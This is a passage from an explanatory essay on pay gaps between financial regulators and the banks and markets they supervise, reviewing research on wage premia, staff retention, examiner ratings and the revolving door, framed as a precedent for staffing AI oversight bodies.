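# Pay gaps between financial regulators and the firms they supervise, as a precedent for AI oversight

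## Who supervises banks and markets, and how much less are they paid?

Financial regulators are public bodies that inspect banks, write the rules for financial markets and punish firms that break them. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they compete for staff with the firms they oversee, which usually pay more. The pay gap is the difference between what a regulator and the industry it supervises pay for comparable work, including bonuses. Critics have blamed it for weak staff, departures to industry and the supervisory failures before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. This history comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because governments have begun to test advanced AI models through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which need people whom AI developers also want to hire and can pay far more. Finance has decades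 of experience with public overseers in that position, though their legal powers, budgets, headcount and will to act varied as well as their pay.

### The agencies and their work

Most of this history concerns supervision, the continuing inspection of a firm's soundness and risk control. At a bank, the regulator's employees who do this are called examiners. They read loan files, question managers, check whether the bank holds enough capital to absorb likely losses, and rate its condition. Much of the work happens in private, and an examiner may press a bank to change course even if it has broken no rule. Rule-writing, a separate job, sets general requirements in advance, such as the minimum capital that every bank must hold. In enforcement, investigators establish that a firm or a person broke a rule, and the agency fines or sues them.

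In the United States, who supervises a bank depends largely on its charter, or licence to operate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the state-chartered banks that have not joined. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings institutions, or thrifts, which lend mainly for housing. Congress abolished it after the 2008 financial crisis and gave most of its work to the OCC. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stock and bond markets, brokers, fund managers and the information that listed companies give investors. It employs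 many lawyers and devotes more of its effort to enforcement than the bank agencies do.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) did nearly all of this work until 2013, when two bodies replaced it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, monitors the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices markets and how firms treat their customers.

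### How regulators' pay is set

Most white-collar employees of the US federal government earn salaries on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades of ten steps each and a supplement for expensive cities. The law caps pay at the top of the scale, and managers have little ability to raise an employee's salary to match an outside offer.

Congress took the bank regulators off the General Schedule in 1989, after hundreds of thrifts had collapsed. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA) let these agencies set their own pay schedules and told them to seek comparable pay and benefits across the agencies. The SEC stayed on the General Schedule for another thirteen years, so its lawyers and accountants could often earn more by moving to a bank regulator, and more still at a Wall Street firm. Congress gave the SEC similar freedom over pay in 2002, through the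 Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act. That year, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office found that inadequate pay was the main reason people left the SEC, according to *The Effect of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation*, a summary of legal research in The Regulatory Review.

Under these laws, pay comparability means matching the pay of other financial regulators, not banks. The FDIC meets the law's aim if it pays what the OCC pays, even if a bank pays double. This discourages the agencies from poaching each other's staff, and a raise at one puts pressure on the others to follow, but no formula ties their pay to the industry's. The Regulatory Review notes that Singapore's monetary authority, by contrast, pegs its salaries to those of the financial industry.

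Most Federal Reserve examiners work for the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose employees are not civil servants. Each Reserve Bank sets its own salaries under the oversight of the Board of Governors, and the system is funded by its own earnings rather than an annual budget from Congress. In the UK, the FCA funds itself through fees on the firms it regulates and designs its own pay structure, while supervisors at the Prudential Regulation Authority are employees of the Bank of England. Figures for "government pay" in either country are therefore a poor guide to what a bank supervisor earns.

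### What finance pays

The most thorough work on the industry's side of the gap is Philippon and Reshef's *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012). They calculated the ratio of the average wage in American finance to the average wage in the rest of the nonfarm private sector from 1909 to 2006. They counted part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones so that differences in hours would not distort the ratio. Their definition of finance covers banks and other lenders, insurers, and a third group that includes investment banks, brokers, hedge funds and private equity.

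Until 1933, finance workers earned on average over 50% more than other private-sector workers. This lead shrank from the mid-1930s and had almost disappeared by 1980, but by 2006 the average finance worker earned 70% more. Philippon and Reshef attribute both the fall and the rise mainly to regulation. Skilled people left finance after Depression-era laws restricted what banks could do, and they returned as Congress and the regulators lifted the restrictions in the 1980s and 1990s. So the pay gap is not a permanent feature of financial supervision. An agency hiring in 1980 was competing with an industry that paid about as much as others. If the two economists are right, the deregulation that changed the supervisors' task also raised the pay of the people who could do it.

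Some of the 70% reflects schooling, since finance employs more educated people. To remove this effect, Philippon and Reshef calculated a benchmark, the wage ratio one would expect if finance workers earned only the normal return on their extra education. They took the share of finance workers with more than a high-school education, subtracted the same share for the rest of the private sector, multiplied the result by the extra pay that college graduates earn in general, and added 1. The excess of the actual ratio over this benchmark is the finance wage premium, the extra pay that finance workers earn over similar workers elsewhere in the private sector. An earlier draft, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), gives an actual ratio of 1.68 for 2005, and the final article puts that year's premium at 51%, so the benchmark must have been about 1.17. The same calculation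 gives a premium of 42% for 1933 and minus 3% for 1980.

Other figures for the premium circulate because the paper went through several versions. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry*, Philippon and Reshef (2010) also adjusted for the risk of unemployment and estimated the premium at about 40%. The figure to use is the 50% in the 2012 article.

The premium is smaller when individual workers are compared. Philippon and Reshef used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to compare workers who were alike in education, experience, sex, race, marital status and place of residence. They found a premium of around 5% until the mid-1980s and more than 20% in 2000. The timing matches the historical series, but the survey records very high wages only up to a cap. Workers in the group that includes investment banks and hedge funds were thirteen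 times as likely as other private-sector workers to hit the cap, so the survey misses much of the pay that regulators have to compete with.

Averages for the whole industry also obscure how much pay varies within it. According to the 2009 draft by Philippon and Reshef, the average wage in that same group of investment firms rose from 1.1 times the average outside finance in 1980 to 3.6 times in 2005. Location matters almost as much. In New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, finance workers of all kinds earned 3.1 times as much as other workers in those states in 2005, compared with 1.6 times in the rest of the country. An FDIC examiner who visits small lenders in Nebraska and an SEC lawyer in Manhattan face very different outside offers, and I doubt any single number could describe both.

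### How much of the premium is rent

How much a regulator would have to pay to hire the same people depends on why the premium exists. Economists use the term "rent" for pay beyond what a worker would need to take and keep the job, given what they could earn elsewhere. In their 2009 draft, Philippon and Reshef attribute 30% to 50% of the wage differential to rents, a figure people often repeat without explaining the method behind it.

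The household survey covers each person twice, a year apart, so Philippon and Reshef could track the wages of people who moved into or out of finance in between. If high pay simply followed talent, a mover's wage would change little, because the talent moves with the person. Before 1986, moving made no such difference to wages. Afterwards, the same person earned about 6% more in finance on average. That 6% is between 30% and 50% of the premium that finance workers earn over workers elsewhere who look similar in the survey, and Philippon and Reshef call this share rent. The abstract describes it more loosely, as a share of the differential between finance and the rest of the private sector, but the method doesn't support applying it to the full 70%.

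The later versions look at whole careers. Pay in finance rises faster with experience than pay elsewhere and varies more from person to person. Between 1991 and 2005, young men in finance started about 9% above young men elsewhere, and their pay then grew about 2.5 percentage points a year faster. A worker who dislikes risk will discount pay that is uncertain and far off, so part of the premium compensates for risk and delay. Philippon and Reshef calculated the starting wage at which such a worker would be indifferent between finance and another career. It was 15.5% below the starting wage elsewhere, whereas actual starting wages in finance were 9% to 16% above it. The gap, 24 to 31 percentage points, is the part of the 50% premium that risk and slow-maturing pay do not explain. The calculation assumes that workers save nothing, which probably overstates how much compensation they need for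 risk. In the 2010 version, Philippon and Reshef put lifetime rents at 16% if workers spend exactly what they earn, but at 40% if they can borrow and save freely.

If a regulator offers an able mathematician what an engineering firm would pay, it still loses to a bank that pays a rent on top. But only people who get jobs in finance collect the rent, so some equally able people remain outside the industry and would work for ordinary pay. Rents can also shrink in a slump. According to a footnote in the 2009 draft, regulators would be able to hire skilled people cheaply that year, as they had in the 1930s.

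How pay in finance grows over a career may matter as much as the average. If a regulator's pay scale resembles that of other employers outside finance, a graduate gives up fairly little pay by starting at the regulator, but much more by staying for ten years. Regulators would then find it harder to keep experienced staff than to hire beginners.

### From the industry's pay to the regulators'

None of the evidence so far measures regulators' salaries. Philippon and Reshef nonetheless concluded in their 2009 draft that it was "impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly-skilled financial workers", and that this explained the failures of regulation. They inferred this from the pay premium in the industry and offered no figures for the agencies' salaries, vacancies, resignations or staff qualifications. The inference is plausible, but it leaves out the agencies' freedom to pay above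 the ordinary federal scale, which they gained in 1989 and 2002.

The 2010 version added a direct comparison, which the final article keeps. Philippon and Reshef divided the pay of top finance executives by the highest salaries of regulators who were not political appointees. The ratio rose from 10 in 1980 to over 60 in 2005, or to 40 without bonuses.

These numbers are less relevant to hiring examiners than they may seem. The executive pay comes from a data set that includes only the very largest financial firms, just five of them in 2005, and hardly any examiner is offered the chance to run one of the country's biggest banks. The regulators' pay is the salary of the Senior Executive Service, the government-wide corps of top career officials. Philippon and Reshef say that its members usually fill the highest career posts at the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and several other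 agencies. By 2005, however, the SEC and the bank regulators could set their own pay, so the government-wide salary may understate what their top officials earned. The ratio shows that pay at the top of finance pulled away from pay at the top of government, but not what a bank would have offered a supervisor with ten years' experience.

The wording of the claim softened between 2009 and 2012. In 2009 it was "clear" that regulators had lacked the human capital to keep up, and the paper's approach provided "an explanation" of regulatory failure. By 2012 "clear" had become "seems", and the explanation was only a "potential" one.

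### The two-to-one estimate

In *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation*, Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, makes a comparison closer to the ordinary employee. He writes that people in the financial industry earn roughly twice as much as their regulators when bonuses are included, and that the gap is even larger at the top. He argues that this disparity leaves regulators less able to process the information they obtain. The Regulatory Review gives the dollar figures behind the ratio, so it can be recalculated.

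| Comparison | Regulator | Industry | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry level, salary only | $51,630 | $90,560 | 1.75 |
| Senior level, salary only | $145,757 | $160,900 | 1.10 |
| Senior level, with average bonus | $145,757 | $300,840 | 2.06 |

The entry-level row compares the average pay of new FDIC employees with the median salary of new investment bankers. The senior rows compare the starting salary of a senior policy analyst at the FDIC with the 2012 earnings of high-level financial managers. The Regulatory Review gives the analyst's salary as $145,757 in one place and $147,757 in another, but using the higher figure only lowers the last ratio from 2.06 to 2.04.

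At the senior level, almost the whole gap is the bonus. Without it, the manager earns about 10% more than the analyst. The $300,840 is the manager's $160,900 plus $139,940, the New York State comptroller's estimate of the average Wall Street bonus for 2010. The two numbers come from different years and probably from different people. The average bonus also mixes traders who collected millions with staff who got very little, and a financial manager at an ordinary bank may receive far less. For comparable people, the ratio of manager to analyst pay is presumably between 1.1 and 2.1, and these data are not enough to narrow that range.

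The entry-level pay gap is wide even without bonuses. But the comparison is with investment banking, one of the best-paid parts of finance, and many new FDIC employees would otherwise have gone to a commercial bank or an accounting firm.

The senior jobs don't match either. The comparison sets a starting salary for an analyst, who supervises few people or none, against the earnings of established high-level managers, who may run departments. A fair test would take people with the same training and years of experience in the same city, and compare what regulators and firms each offered them in the same year.

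Working hours also make a large difference. If a banker worked sixty hours a week and a regulator forty, for example, the entry-level pay ratio of 1.75 would fall to about 1.17 per hour. Philippon and Reshef used hourly wages in their survey comparisons for this reason, whereas Schwarcz's figures are for annual pay.

Pensions and job security also favour the public side, but a comparison of salaries and bonuses leaves them out. Within the private sector, finance jobs used to be safer than others but lost that advantage after the early 1980s. Philippon and Reshef estimated in a 2009 draft that the added risk of unemployment could justify about 6 percentage points of the rise in finance pay. Job security worth that much would close only a small part of a two-to-one pay gap.

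A second calculation gives the same ratio. Schwarcz cites Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys in which federal pay is around 25% below private pay for similar jobs. If finance pays 50% above the private norm and the government pays 25% below it, finance pays twice as much as the government. But the 25% figure describes federal employees in general, and the main financial regulators left the General Schedule so that they could pay more. For their staff, the result is better read as an upper estimate of the average gap, though the gap could be larger when the comparison is with jobs in New York or at hedge funds.

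All these American figures are old, since the wage series ends in 2006 and Schwarcz's salaries date from 2012. Philippon and Reshef expected the premium to disappear within five to ten years if the post-crisis rules took hold, so it would be unwise to quote either the 50% or the two-to-one ratio as current.

### The gap in the United Kingdom

The British evidence is more recent but thinner. Philippon and Reshef cite 2009 work by the economist Tobias Wuergler, which found that finance wages in the UK rose much as they did in the United States after a similar deregulation, while those in France and Germany did not. The evidence on regulators' pay consists of complaints and staff surveys. City AM, a London business newspaper, reported in *Fewer than half of FCA staff happy with pay amid allure of private sector* (2024) that 43% of FCA employees rated their pay favourably, up five points from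 the year before but still the lowest score in the survey.

The same article quotes a House of Lords committee's warning of a "massive pay gap" between regulators and City firms, and its suggestion that the government might have to let regulators exceed their existing pay scales. City AM dates the committee's report only to February, but it is most likely *Who Watches the Watchdogs?*, an inquiry into UK regulators of every kind, from energy to health care. The Industry and Regulators Committee published that report on 8 February 2024, according to UK Parliament's notice, *Urgent reform needed to improve accountability and performance of UK regulators* (2024). The quoted phrase is now more than two years old and doesn't give the size of the gap.

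The FCA's recent history suggests that staff care about more than how much they are paid. In 2022 it raised base salaries, narrowed its salary ranges and scrapped discretionary bonuses. City AM reports that more people left after the change, and by 2024 the FCA said departures had fallen again.

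## Does lower pay leave regulators with less able or less experienced staff?

Low pay could weaken a regulator's staff in several ways. An agency might hire less able people. It might hire well but lose its best people sooner than the others. Or its staff might understand financial products less well than the bankers who design and sell them. Complaints about regulators' pay usually treat these as a single claim, though each can be true without the others. For example, an agency can hire brilliant graduates but lose them after two years, or keep an examiner for thirty years who never learns to value a credit derivative, a contract that pays out when a borrower defaults.

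### Understanding what banks sell

Legal scholars had long observed that regulators know less than the firms they oversee, and they attributed this to delay, since even the most able regulator learns of a new product only after a bank has invented it. Schwarcz is mainly concerned with a second problem, which he attributes to low pay. He argues that even after a bank hands over every document, the agency's staff cannot interpret the information, because the people best able to do so have taken jobs that pay twice as much. If he is right, forcing banks to disclose more would do little good on its own.

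Schwarcz finds complexity in the assets behind a security, in the security itself, and in the market where it trades. To judge a mortgage-backed bond, for instance, an examiner may have to assess how carefully lenders checked the borrowers, work out which investors bear the first losses, and consider what would happen if many funds tried to sell at once. Rule-writers who misunderstand such products may leave dangerous ones alone or write rules that do harm. In enforcement, he thinks the number of staff matters as much as their quality, because investigations and lawsuits need many people.

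The argument depends on two inferences, that lower-paid staff are less able and that less able staff understand less. Schwarcz concedes that rating agencies, bond insurers and the most sophisticated investors also missed or underweighted the early warning signs of the financial crisis. Those firms did not have a regulator's pay scale, which weakens the argument. He concludes only that a smaller pay gap should help regulators understand more.

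### Why a popular job can attract weaker staff

The usual reply is that some people will accept less money for work that serves the public, out of what scholars call public service motivation. If this motivation is strong enough, an agency can pay half what a bank pays and still recruit able people.

Schwarcz finds the evidence mixed. In some studies, highly educated and experienced workers were far more likely than others to choose the public sector, and the nature of the work made up for lower wages. In other studies, public and private employees valued money equally, and pay was decisive even for people with strong public service motivation. He doubts that this motivation can outweigh a two-to-one pay gap for people interested in finance, who presumably care about money more than most.

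In *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, Bond and Glode (2014) quote a British regulator who spoke of having a "higher purpose" than profit, but they know of no systematic evidence on such motives in financial regulation. In their mathematical model of who takes which job, an agency may end up with less able people than the banks because its employees enjoy the work.

The model has high-skill and low-skill workers, who each choose to work for a bank or a regulator. Bankers oversee projects that earn the bank a profit if they succeed. Workers at the regulator investigate bankers, and each investigation either settles whether a banker misbehaved or is inconclusive. High-skill workers succeed more often, by the same proportion in both jobs, so the model does not assume that banks have more use for talent.

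In Bond and Glode's model, banks compete for workers until pay equals the profit a worker brings in. If a successful project earns *p* and a worker succeeds with probability *q*, a bank pays *q* × *p* on average. Regulators have a fixed budget and want as many useful findings from it as possible. Everyone gets a private benefit from working at a regulator, such as the satisfaction of public service, worth Δ in money. Bankers get chances to cheat, worth φ after allowing for the risk of punishment. Bond and Glode consider the case where Δ is larger than φ. A regulator can then attract a worker by paying *q* × *p* − (Δ − φ), which is less than a bank pays.

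This discount is the same amount for every worker, so it cuts a low-skill worker's pay by a larger percentage. In Bond and Glode's example, high-skill workers succeed two times in three and low-skill workers one time in three. A successful project earns 300, and the net benefit of working at a regulator is worth 50. A bank pays 200 for a high-skill worker and 100 for a low-skill one, while a regulator can pay 150 and 50. The high-skill worker costs the regulator three times as much but produces only twice as many findings. The regulator therefore hires low-skill workers first, and hires high-skill ones only if it has money left after hiring every available low-skill worker.

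Schwarcz suggests that public service motivation might make up for low pay. In this model, that motivation explains both why regulators' pay is low and why their staff are less able. A bigger budget would not remove the difference, because the agency would first use the money to hire more low-skill workers.

This invented example extends theirs to a boom. Suppose the profit on a successful project rises from 300 to 450, while the net benefit of working at a regulator stays at 50. The labour market has only six low-skill workers, and the regulatory agencies have a combined budget of 750.

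| Invented example | Normal times | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Bank pay, high-skill | 200 | 300 |
| Bank pay, low-skill | 100 | 150 |
| Regulator pay, high-skill | 150 | 250 |
| Regulator pay, low-skill | 75 | 125 |
| High-skill regulators | 2 | 0 |
| Low-skill regulators | 6 | 6 |
| Regulators' total pay | 750 | 750 |

In normal times, the agencies employ all six low-skill workers and can afford two high-skill ones. Competition between the agencies raises low-skill pay from the minimum of 50 to 75, at which point a finding costs the same from either kind of worker. In the boom, the banks pay more and the agencies have to raise pay too. The six low-skill workers now take up the whole budget, and both high-skill regulators leave for banks. The average regulator's chance of success falls from 42% to 33%. Bankers' chance stays at 67%, so the gap in ability widens.

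A banking boom can narrow the gap in ability between regulators and bankers rather than widen it. This happens if the agencies employed only low-skill workers to begin with and the banks employed some too. The boom would then draw low-skill regulators into banking, which would lower the average ability of bankers and leave that of regulators unchanged. Bond and Glode prove only that average ability in each job falls or stays the same. They mention the widening gap as a common belief, but their model supports it only for agencies that have high-skill staff to lose. Whether the gap widens or narrows, fewer regulators watch more bankers, and misbehaviour increases.

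Bond and Glode acknowledge that their model also depends on weaker regulators being able to replace a strong one, at least to some extent. This is plausible for checking routine loan files, but much less so for the products that worry Schwarcz. Two examiners who cannot follow a derivative contract cannot replace one who can, and an agency that recognised this would have a reason to pay for the more capable one.

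The model also does not show that regulators are less able. Bond and Glode start from the widespread perception that they are, and try to explain it. They quote a 2010 article in The Economist, which said that junior supervisors would "always struggle to keep tabs on smarter, better-paid types". The perception may be correct, but nobody in this literature has given examiners and bankers the same test.

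### How long regulators stay

In another version of Bond and Glode's model, people work for two periods, and starting out at a regulator raises a worker's chance of becoming highly skilled later. Everyone at the regulator could earn more by moving to a bank in mid-career, but the highly skilled would gain the most. If changing jobs has a moderate cost, only they find the move worthwhile, so the regulator loses the most skilled of the staff it trained.

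The evidence on departures is much better than the evidence on ability at hiring, and it comes from *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014). The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households but picks up only about two government financial examiners a year, so in 2013 the researchers instead searched a professional networking website for people who had ever worked at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the OTS or a state banking department. They found 35,604 CVs, or 34,064 after removing duplicates, and about 60% came from the Federal Reserve. The search wasn't limited to examiners, so the results describe the agencies' whole workforce.

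People with a master's degree, a doctorate or a law degree stayed about two years less than their colleagues, a large difference given that half of all stays lasted six years or less. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to stay more than three years, and about 12 points less likely to stay more than five. They had also joined about a year and a half later in their careers, partly because they had spent longer studying.

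Stays became shorter for everyone. About 88% of those who joined in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. If the same proportion left every year, annual departures were about 4% for the earlier group and 14% for the later one. This faster turnover matters a good deal when a new examiner takes a year or two to become useful.

These percentages are estimates from a straight line that Lucca and colleagues fitted to the data, not counts of the people who joined in those two years. The line starts at 88.4% and falls by 1.2 points a year. With education and seniority held constant, it falls by 0.9 points a year and reaches about 70% in 2008. Without those adjustments, the equivalent line for stays of more than five years falls from 65% to 49%.

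Relying on online CVs may exaggerate the decline in retention. Someone who spent eighteen months at the FDIC in the late 1980s could easily have left it off a profile written for employers in 2013, whereas a recent graduate would probably have included a similar stint. Short stays from the early years would then be missing, and retention in 1988 would look better than it was.

A comparison with private employers also makes the decline in retention less striking. Lucca and colleagues collected CVs from people who had worked at the same firms as the former regulators but never at a regulator. About 20% of them changed jobs each year, and the rate rose over the period. Some of the fall in retention at the agencies may therefore reflect a general trend towards shorter jobs. Agency staff also still moved less than workers in private firms. Moves between regulators and the private sector, in both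 directions, totalled only about 9% a year in the regulators' sample.

The study contains no salaries, so it cannot show that pay caused the departures, but it does show that more people left when banks were doing well. From 1988 to 2006, about 2.4% of the people in the sample moved from a regulator to the private sector in an average year, and that share fell by roughly 1.35 percentage points around recessions. Departures were also higher in states where banks were more profitable, and lower where banks had more bad loans. This fits the idea that regulators lose staff when banks want to hire and can afford to pay. But wages and vacancies both rise in good times, and the CVs used in the study don't show whether people left for higher pay or because more jobs were open.

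Bond and Glode's model predicts that a boom will draw away the most skilled regulators. Lucca and colleagues found that highly educated regulators had shorter stays on average, but that their departures rose and fell with the economy about as much as everyone else's. Degrees are a crude measure of skill, so this is weak evidence against the model, though it is the only direct test of the prediction here.

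### Departures from the SEC and the FSA

The clearest evidence that pay itself drives people out comes from the SEC before Congress let it raise salaries in 2002. Its annual turnover averaged 15% in fiscal 2000, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. At that rate, about 12 of a team of 20 would still be there after three years. GAO later told Congress that turnover among the SEC's accountants, lawyers and examiners had been almost twice the federal government average.

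GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001) surveyed current and former employees in these three professions. Pay was the main reason for leaving, and staff also complained of limited opportunities for advancement. GAO's follow-up, *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), described the earlier respondents as overwhelmingly dissatisfied with their pay.

Surveys of this kind probably overstate the importance of pay somewhat, because people who leave for a better-paid job may find it easier to blame the salary than to criticise their managers. Fiscal 2000 also came at the end of a long boom, when other employers were eager to hire lawyers and accountants. Even so, turnover at nearly twice the government average is hard to explain without the better offers these professionals could get elsewhere.

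The surveys show that the SEC lost many people, but not that it lost its best people. Losing many people is a problem whatever their ability. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) reported that staff shortages had delayed regulatory work while the SEC's workload was growing. More employees of the same ability would have helped reduce those delays.

Resignations from Britain's FSA doubled in the second quarter of 2010, according to a Financial Times report that Bond and Glode quote. Banks had begun hiring again and were recruiting the FSA's managers and frontline supervisors. But the government had also just announced that it would break up the agency, which gave staff good reason to look for other work whatever their salaries.

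### Examiners judging the same banks

If weaker or less experienced staff do worse work, it should show in their judgments of banks. Comparing agencies is difficult because they supervise different banks, and a bank can choose its regulator by changing its charter. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem.

State banking departments and federal agencies both supervise state-chartered banks. Under the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. They follow this schedule regardless of the bank's condition, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The ratings run from 1, the best, to 5, and cover capital, the quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, access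 to cash, and exposure to market movements. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination were in the rotation.

Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. When a federal examiner replaced a state one, the bank's rating worsened by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed these decisions, making 55% of the upgrades. They differed most from federal examiners in rating the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgment.

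The tougher federal ratings seem to have been useful warnings, although tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Banks that federal examiners had rated worse than state examiners had were more likely to get into severe trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two ratings went with a 40% higher likelihood of such trouble. Agarwal and colleagues think state leniency probably delayed action, but they do not claim that it caused the trouble.

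They then examined why some states were more lenient than others. The table shows how much the gap between state and federal ratings grew when each condition worsened by one standard deviation.

| Condition in the state | Approximate increase in the gap |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | 50% |
| Lower quality of examiners | 25% |
| Slower growth in house prices | 20% |
| Less spending on training | 10% |

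Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state examiners were reluctant to press banks when jobs and lending were at risk. That is more about willingness to act than ability. But examiners' quality and training also mattered, and states where a larger share of examiners had more than five years' experience were less lenient. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised made a detectable difference.

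Poor training might make ratings more lenient, rather than just less reliable in both directions, partly because an examiner who misses a problem has no grounds for a downgrade. All the banks in the rotation started with good ratings, so a missed problem would usually leave a good rating in place. This is the closest the evidence comes to Schwarcz's claim about processing information, since state and federal examiners were looking at the same banks under the same rules.

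State examiners were also about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, when a bank was one standard deviation larger. Bigger banks are more complicated, so state examiners may have understood them less well. Or they may have been more lenient because bigger banks employ more local people, pay higher fees to the state and can more easily switch to another regulator. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

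The study measures training, experience and budgets, but not state and federal examiners' pay. It supports the view that better-prepared examiners are tougher, but does not show that higher salaries would lead to better-prepared examiners. In the published version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) write that resources account for the difference only "to some extent", a more cautious claim than in the 2013 draft.

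### Tenure and ability

Agarwal and colleagues had no direct measure of examiners' quality, so they used the share of a state's examiners who later found jobs in finance, assuming that banks and other firms hire the better ones. By this measure, a state that loses many examiners to industry has good examiners, even though its retention rate is low. Firms may also have hired examiners for their contacts or their knowledge of the rules, or because the state had many jobs in finance. But if the assumption is even roughly right, a low departure rate can mean that other employers do not want the agency's staff.

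The best-supported of the three claims is that regulators lose their more educated staff sooner. The evidence covers tens of thousands of careers, but it measures degrees rather than performance at work. The SEC surveys add evidence that pay was a major reason for leaving. The effects of training and experience on ratings indirectly support the claim that regulators' staff understand products less well. The claim that regulators hire weaker people rests mostly on a model and on common opinion. Long-serving examiners have knowledge of particular banks and of how earlier problems developed that a clever newcomer lacks. But long service does not make an examiner able, so the fall in retention since 1988 is evidence that regulators have lost experience rather than talent.

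## Do regulators who hope for industry jobs go easy on the industry?

An examiner who could double her pay at a bank has reason to care what banks think of her. The revolving door is the usual name for the movement of staff between regulators and the industry they regulate. Critics say it leads to regulatory capture, in which regulators serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the financial crisis, proposed a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. But the hope of a better job could also make officials work harder. Which effect is stronger depends on what employers want from the regulators they hire.

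### Three hypotheses

Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, firms reward leniency with jobs. An official who hopes to apply to a bank next year may avoid annoying it this year, even without a bargain or a conversation with the bank. If this is common, officials who later join the industry should be more lenient than those who stay, especially towards the firms that hire them.

However, a bank or law firm may care more about skill, and an official's record is good evidence of it. An ambitious official would then take on hard cases and press them. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call this the human capital hypothesis and trace it to theoretical work by Che (1995) and Salant (1995). In one version of Che's model, the most able officials leave, but the agency still gains from allowing them to leave because its staff work harder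 in the hope of an offer. If this hypothesis is right, officials who later leave should be tougher than their colleagues, especially if their next employer values what they learned.

A related idea, regulatory schooling, is that people work at a regulator to learn complex rules, and industry then pays them for knowing those rules. Officials who profit from complexity may favour rules that are more complicated than necessary. If people treat regulators as schools, more should join when enforcement is intense and there is most to learn, and more should leave then or soon afterwards, when their knowledge is worth most.

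One examiner can behave in all these ways. She might be strict with nineteen banks to build a reputation and lenient with the twentieth, where she hopes to work. She would look strict overall, and a researcher who looked only at her average would miss the favour.

### Why the question is hard to test

People who leave a regulator differ from those who stay. The SEC lawyers in deHaan and colleagues' study who left for law firms were much more likely to have Ivy League degrees. If such lawyers also win larger penalties, the reason may be their ability rather than their hopes of a new job. deHaan and colleagues reply that the reason matters little for policy, since the agency gets tougher enforcement either way. But it would matter if the outside jobs disappeared, because lawyers who had worked hard only to impress employers might then ease off.

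Regulators who stayed may have wanted industry jobs too. Suppose a whole department goes easy on banks in the hope of job offers, but only some of its staff receive one. Those who leave will then look no more lenient than those who stay, so comparing the two groups won't reveal the incentive.

Favours are also hard to detect, because the SEC does not disclose which investigations it drops and bank examiners' ratings are confidential. Even when an official is visibly generous to a future employer, the motive may be innocent. An official who sees a firm do good work may approve the work and later want a job there.

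### Bank regulators and enforcement

Lucca and colleagues used their collection of about 34,000 online CVs to test the quid pro quo hypothesis against regulatory schooling. For each state and year, they counted the harshest formal measures federal agencies took against banks: cease-and-desist orders, directives to banks short of capital, and terminations or suspensions of deposit insurance. They left out fines and bans, which mostly punish individuals, and formal agreements, which the federal courts do not enforce. They then estimated how a person's likelihood of joining or leaving a regulator changed with the number of measures the person's agency took in that state and year.

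Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when their agency was being harsh, though fewer should have left if regulators were trading leniency for jobs. Many more people also joined the agencies at those times, and the coefficient for joining (0.245) was about six times the one for leaving (0.04). The pattern remained when Lucca and colleagues compared different states in the same year, so national recessions do not explain it. They concluded that the evidence fitted regulatory schooling but not quid pro quo.

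A simpler explanation than schooling for the rise in joining is that when many banks are in trouble, agencies both take harsh measures and need more staff. Comparing states within a year does not remove this problem, because banks in one state can be failing while those in another are healthy. The rise in departures is harder to explain this way, but it fits the human capital hypothesis as well as it fits schooling. Lucca and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of enforcement measures does not show how complex the rules were.

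The larger weakness is that these data describe whole agencies within each state, not individual decisions. A few examiners could have protected their future employers without visibly changing the total. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say that it cannot rule out distortions on a smaller scale. The link that Agarwal and colleagues found between tougher state ratings and departures to industry makes widespread leniency less likely, but it also comes from comparing whole departments.

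### SEC lawyers

DeHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers until 2011. They took the names from the court dockets of 284 civil lawsuits that the SEC brought between 1990 and 2007 over misleading company accounts. By 2011, 196 of the lawyers were still at the SEC, 103 had joined private law firms, and 37 had gone elsewhere.

They measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also involved criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC sued the company's chief executive personally. Suing a chief executive usually takes more effort, because individuals defend themselves harder than companies do. It may also antagonise people who could later help an SEC lawyer's career. Whether the SEC won or settled would not show how tough it was, since 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can be harsh or mild.

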